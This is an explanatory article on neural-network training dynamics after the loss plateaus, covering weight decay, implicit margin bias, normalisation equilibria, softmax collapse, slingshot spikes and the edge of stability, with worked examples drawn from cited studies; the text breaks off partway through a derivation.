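# What keeps changing inside a neural network after its training loss stops improving

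## What does it mean for the loss to stop improving, and why do the weights keep moving?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, and combines it with the weights through long chains of simple arithmetic. The result is an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows or which word comes next. Training starts with random weights and a collection of examples with known answers, called the training data. It then adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts those examples.

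The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. How far the weights move depends on the learning rate, or step size, which the engineer chooses. One pass through the training data is called an epoch. Because a full pass for every step would be slow, most training computes each step's gradient on a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its steps scatter around the direction that the full training data would give.

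Engineers lower the training loss to get a network that generalises, meaning it performs well on data that wasn't used in training. They hold back some examples as test data to check this. They also save checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Any network a company evaluates or releases is one of these checkpoints.

The training loss typically drops fast and then reaches a plateau, where it hardly changes. The weights can keep moving during this plateau. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training on five standard image-recognition networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' performance had already converged, but over ten more epochs the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their distance from the original checkpoint grew as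 a power of the number of steps.

### Three situations that all look like a flat line

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, while its loss also depends on how confident it is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, though both may count as correct. So the error can reach zero well before the loss stops falling. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, recorded this in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the weight norm of the final layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

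| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Weight norm, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 27.5 |

Between the last two rows, the loss fell by a factor of three and the weights grew, but the difference in loss would be invisible on an ordinary plot.

Those rows also fit the second situation, in which the training loss is near zero and has almost no room to improve. Whether the loss can reach zero depends partly on the loss function. Squared error, the squared difference between output and target, can be exactly zero at finite weights, and then the gradient is zero too. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, and so does squared error in some networks because of the way they produce their output. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained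 a network with nine adjustable numbers on exclusive-or, the logical rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A squashing function keeps the network's output strictly between 0 and 1, so it can never equal the targets 0 and 1. Late in training the loss fell roughly as one over the number of epochs, and all nine numbers kept drifting until training ended.

The same small network shows why the height of a plateau matters. For about the first 70,000 epochs, its loss stayed around 0.25, which is the loss a network gets by outputting 0.5 for every input. The loss then dropped abruptly. Anyone who stopped training at epoch 50,000 would have seen a flat loss even though the network had learned nothing.

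In the third situation, the training loss levels off well above zero. This is normal in language-model pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. No model can predict text with certainty, since most sentences could continue in several ways. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, therefore split the loss into an irreducible part, which even the best possible predictor would have, and a reducible part, which is how much the model's loss exceeds that minimum. For web text from August 2026, they estimate the irreducible part at about 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334 (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and a byte is roughly one character of English). At 0.317, the best possible predictor would give the correct next byte a geometric average probability of about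 73%.

In real models, the loss flattens out before it reaches its floor. In the fits of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the reducible part of the loss shrinks as a power of model size, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31 for public models. At an exponent of 0.25, halving the reducible part takes sixteen times as many weights. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which adds a similar term for the amount of training data and a constant E for the floor. The curve flattens as the loss nears E.

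Researchers disagree about how high the floor is. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas fitted to models of program code. The Chinchilla formula implies a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula implies one close to zero. The argument for a low floor is that a long enough stretch of preceding text is almost always unique in the data, so only one continuation follows it. That seems right for a fixed body of text that a model could memorise, but the argument is weaker for new text, where more than one continuation is possible. Whichever formula is right, a flat pretraining loss shows that progress has become slow, but it doesn't show that the model has learned all there is to learn.

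### Why a flat loss does not pin down the weights

Suppose a model predicts a·x + b, with two weights a and b, and the training data consist of one example with input 1 and answer 1. Every pair (a, b) with a + b = 1 has zero loss. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all satisfy this equation, but for the input 2 they predict 2, 1 and 4. Because there are two weights and only one constraint, the weights can move along the line a + b = 1 without changing the training loss.

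Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the same count holds for networks. With n weights and d training examples, and n larger than d, the weight settings with zero loss generally form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, provided any exist. The proof requires the network's functions to be smooth, and the data may need an arbitrarily small adjustment. In a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, each with a single number as its answer, the weights could move along this surface in 950,000 independent directions. Cooper also showed that, at a point on the surface, the loss curves upward in d directions and is level, to second order, in the other n − d.

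Solutions on this surface give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on any other input. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, trained a small network on twelve points in the plane from five random starting positions. All five runs reached zero training error, but the learned curves differed noticeably between the points.

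It is harder to say whether one could move from any solution to any other without raising the loss. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that all the minima lie in a single connected valley if the network has a wide enough layer, for instance a first layer with more than twice as many units as there are training examples. But it is not enough for the network to be wide relative to the one that generated the data. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs, for a two-layer network of any width, a dataset whose best solutions are disconnected.

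Despite the counterexample, experiments have found separately trained networks joined by paths of almost constant low loss. *Model Merging* (2026) collects such results but warns that no general theorem covers arbitrary deep networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) trained pairs of small networks independently on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97) and found paths between them along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results. This is good evidence for one connected low-loss region in that task, though a path with loss below 0.0015 need not stay at the minimum.

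Whether distant solutions are connected has limited bearing on what happens late in training, because training that moves in small steps stays on the connected piece it first reached. "The set of minimisers" will therefore mean one connected collection of weight settings that all reach the same lowest training loss. The counting argument for such a set assumes more weights than constraints. That assumption fails for a language model trained on more pieces of text than it has weights, and when the loss is well above zero, there may be no such set nearby. The loss may still be nearly flat in some directions, but this has to be measured in each case.

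### What moves the weights once the loss is flat

Something still has to push the weights along a level direction. One cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Early in training, the gradient of the loss has a much larger effect than weight decay. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) describes weight decay as the main driver of movement after the network fits its data, when that gradient has almost vanished and the loss no longer favours one solution over another. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a version of this for very weak decay, in which the weights first reach the set of minimisers and then move slowly along it towards a smaller norm.

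Noise also keeps the weights moving. SGD uses a different batch at each step, and the gradient varies from batch to batch. But if the network fits every example exactly, every batch has a zero gradient, so the noise disappears along with the loss unless it has another source. Blanc and colleagues supplied one by adding a fresh random error to the training answers at each step. Without the added noise, their network stopped at a curve of length 5.2 through its training points. With it, the network first reached nearly zero training error and then, over a much longer time, moved to a simpler curve of length 4.3. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a general mathematical account of such drift. Language-model pretraining should always have some noise, because the next word is never completely predictable.

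Cross-entropy also keeps the weights moving, because a larger score for the correct class always lowers the loss slightly. Suppose a two-class network already gets an example right, with a score of 5 in favour of the correct class. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁵), about 0.0067, and doubling the score to 10 cuts that to 0.000045. The easiest way to raise the score is to make the weights larger. Soudry and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier whose classes a straight boundary can separate, no finite weights minimise the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps lowering the loss without reaching a set of minimisers to move along, and the norm of the weights grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of the number of steps. The CIFAR-10 table above shows the same slow growth in a deep network.

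Finally, the step size can be too large for the part of the loss surface the weights have reached. In a steep-sided valley, a long step downhill lands on the opposite slope, higher than it started. The weights can then settle only in a wider valley, even if the loss at the bottom of the steep one is zero.

### A network with two weights

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows most of this. It has two weights, u and v, in a row, so that it multiplies its input by u and then by v. The training data are a single example with input 1 and answer 1, and the loss is

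L = ½(uv − 1)².

Any pair with uv = 1 gives zero loss, and these pairs form a hyperbola. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) includes a contour map of the same loss without the ½. It shows that the valley around the hyperbola is broad near (1, 1) and narrow farther out along the axes. If training starts at u = 4 and v = 0.25, the loss is already zero and the squared norm u² + v² is 16.06.

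Consider first gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights follow

du/dt = −(uv − 1)v and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u.

At the starting point both right-hand sides are zero, so u and v don't move. From any other point, u² and v² change at the same rate, −2(uv − 1)uv, so their difference D = u² − v² stays constant. If u and v start with different magnitudes, they therefore end with different magnitudes. The loss pulls the weights onto the hyperbola but doesn't determine where on it they should be.

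Weight decay of strength λ adds −λu to the first equation and −λv to the second. The loss terms still cancel in dD/dt, leaving dD/dt = −2λD, so D shrinks as e^(−2λt). Since uv stays close to 1, the identity (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)² gives a squared norm u² + v² of about √(D² + 4). For λ = 0.01, these formulas give the following values.

| Time t | u | v | u² + v² | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
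| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 2.93 | 0.00002 |
| 200 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 0.00005 |

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so at a step size of 0.01 the third row comes after 10,000 steps. By then the squared norm has fallen by more than four fifths and is approaching a value just under 2. The loss has, if anything, gone up, but it stays below 0.0001 throughout, so at an ordinary scale its plot looks like a flat line at zero.

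The tiny rise occurs because decay keeps pulling the product uv below 1 while the loss pulls it back. The two balance at u = v with uv = 1 − λ, where the loss is λ²/2. With stronger decay, the weights reach this balance sooner but settle further from the hyperbola. *Minnorm training* (2018) shows both effects in a similar two-weight chain. After 20,000 epochs, a run with decay 0.05 had converged to a point visibly off the zero-loss curve, while a run with decay 0.005 had reached the curve and was still moving slowly along it.

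Unlike a larger network, this one computes only the product uv, so all the points on the hyperbola give the same output for every input, and moving from 16.06 to 2 barely changes the network's behaviour. In a larger network, solutions that agree on the training data can differ on other inputs, so the same kind of movement can change what the network does on new inputs.

If we now switch the decay off and take steps of finite size η, the relevant quantity around a point on the hyperbola is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upward there. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its principal directions. For this network, on the hyperbola, one eigenvalue is zero (the direction along the curve) and the other is u² + v². The sharpness is therefore u² + v², which is also the squared norm, whether we measure it by the largest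 eigenvalue or by the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues.

One step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement across the valley by 1 − η(u² + v²). The displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. With η = 0.2 the limit is 10. The sharpness at the starting point is 16.06, which makes the factor −2.2, so each step reverses a small displacement and more than doubles it. Weights placed exactly at u = 4, v = 0.25 would stay there, but if v is 0.26 instead, the loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 17 in seven steps. The eighth step happens to land at u = 0.64, v = 1.33, in a much wider part of the valley, and from there the weights converge to a solution with u² + v² of about 2.4.

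Finite steps can do this because they break the conservation law. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses the exact rule for losses that depend only on a product of two weights. For the loss here, each step multiplies D by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². This factor is nearly 1 when the steps and errors are small. In the large steps just described it was far from 1, and on the eighth step it was negative, which changed the sign of D and left v larger than u.

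A still larger step size would have kept the run from converging. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact critical step size for this problem, which is 0.249 for u = 4, v = 0.25. Above that, gradient descent fails to converge from almost any nearby start. Just below it, they showed, the solution the run reaches is so sensitive to the start that it is in effect unpredictable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, had earlier proved, for a slightly narrower range of step sizes, that the final squared norm is at most 2/η. In one of their runs, which used ten-component vectors in place of u and v, a step size of 0.0122 reduced the distance between the two vectors from 18 to 0.015.

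The escape can also be gradual. Gan proved this for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy for two classes. A run that starts near a solution slightly too sharp for its step size η bounces from side to side while the sharpness (largest eigenvalue) slowly declines, until it settles just under 2/η. Plain squared error does not meet the theorem's conditions, which is consistent with the run above ending far below the limit of 10.

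Weight norm and sharpness were equal throughout this example, but that does not carry over to real networks. Adding a third weight is enough to make them differ. With L = ½(uvw − 1)², the sharpness at a solution (again both largest eigenvalue and trace) is 1/u² + 1/v² + 1/w². The solution (4, ½, ½) has a squared norm of 16.5 and a sharpness of 8.1, while (3, 3, 1/9) has a slightly larger squared norm of 18.0 and a sharpness of 81. With cross-entropy, the two can move in opposite directions. Gan notes that for logistic regression on separable data, the minimum lies at infinitely large weights, where the sharpness vanishes.

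## What happens to the size of the weights?

Weight decay pushes the weight norm down, while cross-entropy pushes it up. Whether the norm falls or rises after the training loss flattens depends largely on which effect is stronger, though normalisation layers and rounding errors complicate both cases.

### With weight decay, the weights slide towards a smaller norm

The two-weight network slid along its hyperbola because nothing opposed weight decay in that direction. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues extends this to a broad class of training losses. It concerns gradient flow on a training loss F with weight decay of strength λ:

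dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

As λ goes to zero, the path splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without decay, which leads to a point on the set of minimisers. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they move along the set. The decay term −λw points at the origin, so in general part of it points off the set and part runs along it. The loss cancels the part that points off the set, because even a small step off it creates a gradient that pushes the weights back. The remaining part moves the weights along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. This constrained descent is called a Riemannian gradient flow.

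The earlier model a·x + b, whose minimisers form the line a + b = 1, is a simple example. If training has reached (a, b) = (3, −2), weight decay then keeps a + b close to 1 but shrinks a − b as e^(−λt). The weights are near (1.42, −0.42) at t = 1/λ and end near (½, ½), the point on the line closest to the origin. The prediction for the training input hardly changes, while the prediction for input 2 falls from 4 to 2.4 and finally to 1.5.

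The theorem assumes that F is smooth (its third derivative exists and doesn't change abruptly) and has no pathological oscillations, which holds for the usual combinations of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. It also assumes that the path without decay stays bounded. The set this path reaches must be a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction perpendicular to that surface.

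Cross-entropy on data the network can classify perfectly fails the boundedness condition, because the weights grow forever. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, fail the smoothness condition. The theorem also covers only infinitely small training steps, in the limit as weight decay goes to zero, and the weights may stop at a point where their norm is only locally smallest. It doesn't imply that the smaller-norm solution predicts new data better.

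The behaviour seems to extend somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers. Boursier and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points, using squared error and λ = 0.001. The training loss was nearly zero by t = 1. The norm of the weights began to fall around t = 1/λ = 1,000, and by about t = 100,000 the weights had reached a solution with a much lower norm and still zero training loss.

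### How many steps the slide takes

At a learning rate of η, a time of 1/λ is 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps, over which decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its size. With λ = 0.01, the same shrinkage would take about 333,000 steps.

These settings are realistic. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models, which usually train with the optimiser AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so that all weights take steps of similar length, and it applies weight decay separately. The two-phase theorem doesn't cover AdamW, but the timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps still applies because it depends only on the decay factor. It is also roughly the number of recent updates that the current weights average over.

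Two details can change the length of the clock. Some software multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step instead of 1 − ηλ, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out, which makes the clock 1/λ steps, with a much smaller λ. Most runs also lower the learning rate during training, which lengthens the clock. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights at λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 4.5×10⁻⁴, so the clock was about 22,000 steps at the peak. Their run had 80,957 steps, but it lasted only about two clock periods after accounting for the falling learning rate.

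Training for longer doesn't necessarily help either. *Straight to Zero* describes a rule that divides λ by K when the dataset grows by a factor of K. Under that rule, a longer run contains as many clock periods as a shorter one, so it gets no further along the slide.

### Without weight decay, the norm grows logarithmically

Suppose a classifier has one weight w and one training example, and its loss is e^(−w), which is close to cross-entropy when w is large. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = e^(−w). If w starts at 0, the solution is w = ln(1 + t), and the loss is 1/(1 + t). The weight never stops growing, but it grows more slowly as the gradient shrinks.

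| Time t | Weight w | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.00000001 |

From each row to the next, the weight doubles and the time is squared, because the weight grows with the logarithm of time and 2 ln t = ln t². A run that took 10,000 steps to reach some norm needs around 100 million steps to double it.

For linear classifiers with any number of weights, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues also gives the direction in which the weights grow. If the classes are separable and the step size is small enough, then from any starting point

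w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is a fixed vector and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. An example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−s). As the weights grow, all the scores grow with them, and the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate the gradient. Those are the examples nearest the boundary, so training ends up pushing the boundary away from them.

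The direction converges slowly. The gap between the current margin and the best possible one shrinks as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time, whereas the loss falls as 1/t. Most of the improvement in the boundary therefore happens when the training loss already looks like zero. The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that on a simple dataset, Adam, from which AdamW derives, reached zero training error but didn't converge to the same boundary as gradient descent.

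The norm of the last layer in their CIFAR-10 network grew roughly logarithmically, rising by about 7.3 for each tenfold increase in epochs. If that trend continued, the norm would take until about epoch 23 million to double from its value at epoch 4,000. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the classification error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights made the network more confident about the images it still got wrong.

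Lyu and Li (2019) proved a weaker version for deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) has this property. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, the norm grows as (ln t)^(1/L). Doubling the norm then requires raising the training time to the power 2^L, which is the fourth power for two layers. The output scores still grow as ln t, so they double when the training time is squared.

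Lyu and Li also studied the normalised margin, which is the lowest score on any training example divided by the norm to the power L. They proved that a smoothed version of it never decreases from that point on. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but these points may not have the largest margin. In their test on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, to offset the shrinking gradient, the margin rose several times as fast.

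### Normalisation layers change what the norm means

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations (the numbers passing through the network) to a standard size. If all the weights feeding such a layer grow tenfold, the layer divides out the factor of ten and the network's output stays the same, so those weights affect the output only through their direction.

The length of the weight vector still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a long vector by a smaller angle than a short one. For Adam and similar optimisers, the angle is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the vector's length, a ratio called the effective learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow, so the effective learning rate is η divided by the squared length.

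Since the length of these weights doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step makes a vector slightly longer. Steps of constant size in random directions would therefore make the weights' length grow as the square root of the number of steps, much faster than a logarithm. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found square-root growth in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights. However, T5 used a different optimiser, and the match may have another cause.

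Weight decay stops this growth. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where, under the assumption that noise dominates the updates. For a vector of C weights under AdamW, each step adds about η²C to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2ηλ times the squared norm. The two balance when

norm = √(ηC / 2λ).

With η = 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the typical size of a single weight at this equilibrium is 0.039, whatever its starting size. The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is about 17,000 steps here.

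At equilibrium, the weight vector keeps rotating while its norm stays constant. With AdamW's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the formulas of Kosson and colleagues imply that the vector turns by about 0.1 degrees per step. This rotation follows from the geometry of the steps and doesn't require the loss to be falling, so it can continue at the same rate throughout a plateau. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) proves, under similar assumptions, that weight decay sets both the equilibrium norm and the turning angle for AdamW and for Muon, a newer optimiser.

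This differs from the decline that the two-phase theorem describes. For weights that feed a normalisation layer, gradient flow with decay would shrink the norm towards zero, because infinitely small perpendicular steps add no length. The equilibrium exists only because real steps have a finite size. Shrinking these weights doesn't change the network's outputs, so a falling norm in such a layer is no sign that the network is becoming simpler.

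### Measurements in language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many normalisation layers, but rescaling a transformer's weights still changes its output somewhat. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effective learning rate still determines the training loss. They trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight norms, but kept the ratio of learning rate to weight norm the same in both models at every step. In 26 such comparisons, on models of up to a billion weights, the loss curves differed by 0.0025 on average in the median case and never by more than 0.005. Changing only the random seed made a larger difference, between 0.011 and 0.016.

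They also removed weight decay from a run and adjusted only the learning rate to restore the original ratio. The loss curve again matched closely, with a mean difference of 0.0048. For training loss, at least, weight decay in pretraining therefore seems to work mainly by controlling the effective learning rate. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports the same agreement for training that holds the norms fixed. The reason isn't fully clear. When Liu and colleagues froze some adjustable factors in the normalisation layers, which should have made the weights' length matter even less, the match got worse.

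Language models differ in whether they reach the equilibrium norm, and so do the parts of a single model. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, which used 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. These matrices determine which earlier words the model attends to. The norms of the value matrices, which carry the information passed along, grew until the end, but more and more slowly. This fits the theory, because the model normalises its queries and keys but not its values. The norm of the output layer peaked near 100 billion tokens and then declined.

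Over much of this period the training loss was flat and well above zero. Its running average was 2.56 at 150 billion tokens and 2.60 at 400 billion, and Donaghy and colleagues attributed the fluctuations to the mix of data in each batch. The loss on a fixed held-out set was still falling, from 2.65 to 2.58.

Other models stop training well before their weights reach equilibrium. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and compared the length of each training run with its weight-decay clock. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, trained for 1.43 clock periods. The typical weight size in its attention output matrices peaked early and then fell by 46%. The model with 6.9 billion weights trained for less than 0.2 periods, and its weights were still growing at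 the last checkpoint. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on learning rate in models with 22 to 707 million weights, where the norm approaches equilibrium more slowly at small learning rates. So the weights of a released large model may well have still been changing in size when training stopped.

### When rounding error stops learning

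The logarithmic law assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the correct class's score is more than about 16 above every other score, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the computed loss is exactly 0.

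Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. The gradient for the correct class also becomes zero, so the network learns nothing more about the right answer from that example. In the one-weight example above, the score would take about nine million units of time to reach 16. Adam can reach it much sooner because it divides small gradients by their own size, so it keeps taking full steps.

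Prieto and colleagues trained small networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. After the networks had fitted the training data, the gradient lined up closely with a direction that scales up all the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened later when they computed the softmax with 64 bits and earlier with 16. When they set the correct-class gradients to zero by hand, progress stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradients are the cause.

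They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks that had been stuck at chance on the test data now learned the task, still without weight decay, even though their weight norm increased substantially. Late generalisation therefore does not require a shrinking norm, though one may play a role in runs that use weight decay.

### Slingshots

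Rounding can also destabilise a run that looks finished. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. It fitted its training data within about 300 steps. Long after that, the run went through repeated cycles in which the norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low, then the loss spiked and the norm levelled off. The network's internal activations hardly changed while the norm grew, but changed quickly at the spike.

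Thilak and colleagues saw these slingshots in several kinds of network trained with Adam, AdamW or RMSProp, but not with SGD. Unlike SGD, those three optimisers rescale gradients by their recent size. They suspected that the growing weights reached a region where the loss curved too sharply for the optimiser's steps. Consistent with this, they measured a peak in curvature along the update direction around each spike.

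Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to softmax collapse instead. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the classes sum to zero on every example. After collapse, the correct class's gradient is zero but the wrong classes still have tiny non-zero gradients, so the sum is no longer zero. This makes the average of the last layer's weight vectors drift in the direction opposite to the average activation, which then drifts away from it. Each drift speeds up the other, so both averages grow exponentially, whereas the theory predicts logarithmic growth in exact arithmetic.

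Eventually the correct class's lead on some example drops back below 16, and that example's gradient reappears. By then Adam has adapted to extremely small gradients, so it takes a huge step. In the experiments, typical changes to the last layer's weights jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

The evidence for this account is strong. Computing the loss in 64 bits and everything else in 32 removed the spikes, as did forcing the gradients to sum to zero. High curvature may still accompany a slingshot, but it can't be the main cause if a more precise loss calculation is enough to prevent one. Spikes appeared in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs with four architectures, but not in ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, whose remaining errors shrank too fast for the drift to build up.

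Most of these experiments computed each gradient on the full training set. With small random batches, some examples usually keep a normal gradient, which stops Adam's steps from becoming so large. An image classifier trained on batches of 256 had no spikes after a million steps, even though about half its examples had collapsed and its scores were growing fast.

In a language model with 110 million weights, trained without weight decay, about 3% of the tokens in each step had a computed loss of exactly zero. These tokens were highly predictable, such as parts of "example.org". But computing the loss in 64 bits didn't curb the growth of the model's scores. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 498 with 64 bits and 183 with 32 bits. Liu and colleagues think that the very uneven frequencies of words drive this growth and that rounding partly holds it back. So the rounding explanation is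 well supported for small classifiers, but it doesn't explain why the scores of language models grow.

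## Do networks drift towards flatter solutions?

Whether a network drifts towards flatter solutions depends mainly on the noise in its training. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, tends to make a network sharper until it reaches a limit set by the step size. Near zero training loss, random errors in the training answers move the weights towards flatter solutions, but noise with a different structure can move them towards sharper ones.

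The two measures of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace, were equal in the two-weight network but can differ greatly in a larger one. The largest eigenvalue determines whether a gradient step overshoots. The trace determines how much the loss rises when the weights are slightly wrong. If every weight at a minimum receives a small independent random error of variance s², the average rise is ½s² times the trace. A trace of 1,000 could come from a single direction of curvature 1,000 or from a thousand directions of curvature 1. At a step size η of 0.01, gradient descent is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η, or 200, so it would be unstable at the first minimum and stable at the second.

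### The edge of stability

Gradient descent usually does not spend all of training in regions where the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image-recognition network built much like a language model, on part of CIFAR-10. They used squared error, full-batch gradient descent and a step size of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue rose steadily and reached 2/η, which is 200 here, after about 2,900 steps. This rise, called progressive sharpening, is common in neural networks, but Cohen and colleagues note that it still has no theoretical explanation.

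Once the eigenvalue passed 200, the weights began to bounce from side to side along the steepest direction, a little further each time, and the training loss went up. In a perfectly quadratic valley the bounces would have kept growing, but here the eigenvalue suddenly dropped below 200 and they died down. Then the eigenvalue started to rise again, and the cycle repeated. The loss went up and down over short stretches but fell over long ones. This regime is called the edge of stability.

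The sudden drop comes from a term that the usual quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from the centre w̄ of the bounce, along the steepest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the largest eigenvalue and ∇S is its own gradient. The term xSu changes sign with each bounce, so it averages out. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step therefore also moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness. The effect is negligible while the bounces are small and grows quickly as they get larger.

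To find where the weights go in the long run, Cohen and colleagues average over the bounces. When only one direction is unstable, the averaged path, which they call the central flow, follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². They find σ² without modelling the individual bounces. Since experiments show that S stays near 2/η, σ² must have the value that exactly cancels progressive sharpening:

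σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

In effect, the central flow follows the gradient of the loss after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. In the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the real weights and predicted the size of the bounces, while ordinary gradient flow moved steadily away from the real weights. The loss along the central flow also falls smoothly, even when the measured loss jumps around.

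The central flow takes it as given that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, derives this instead. The model follows the centre of the bounce, its direction and its size x, and the size obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

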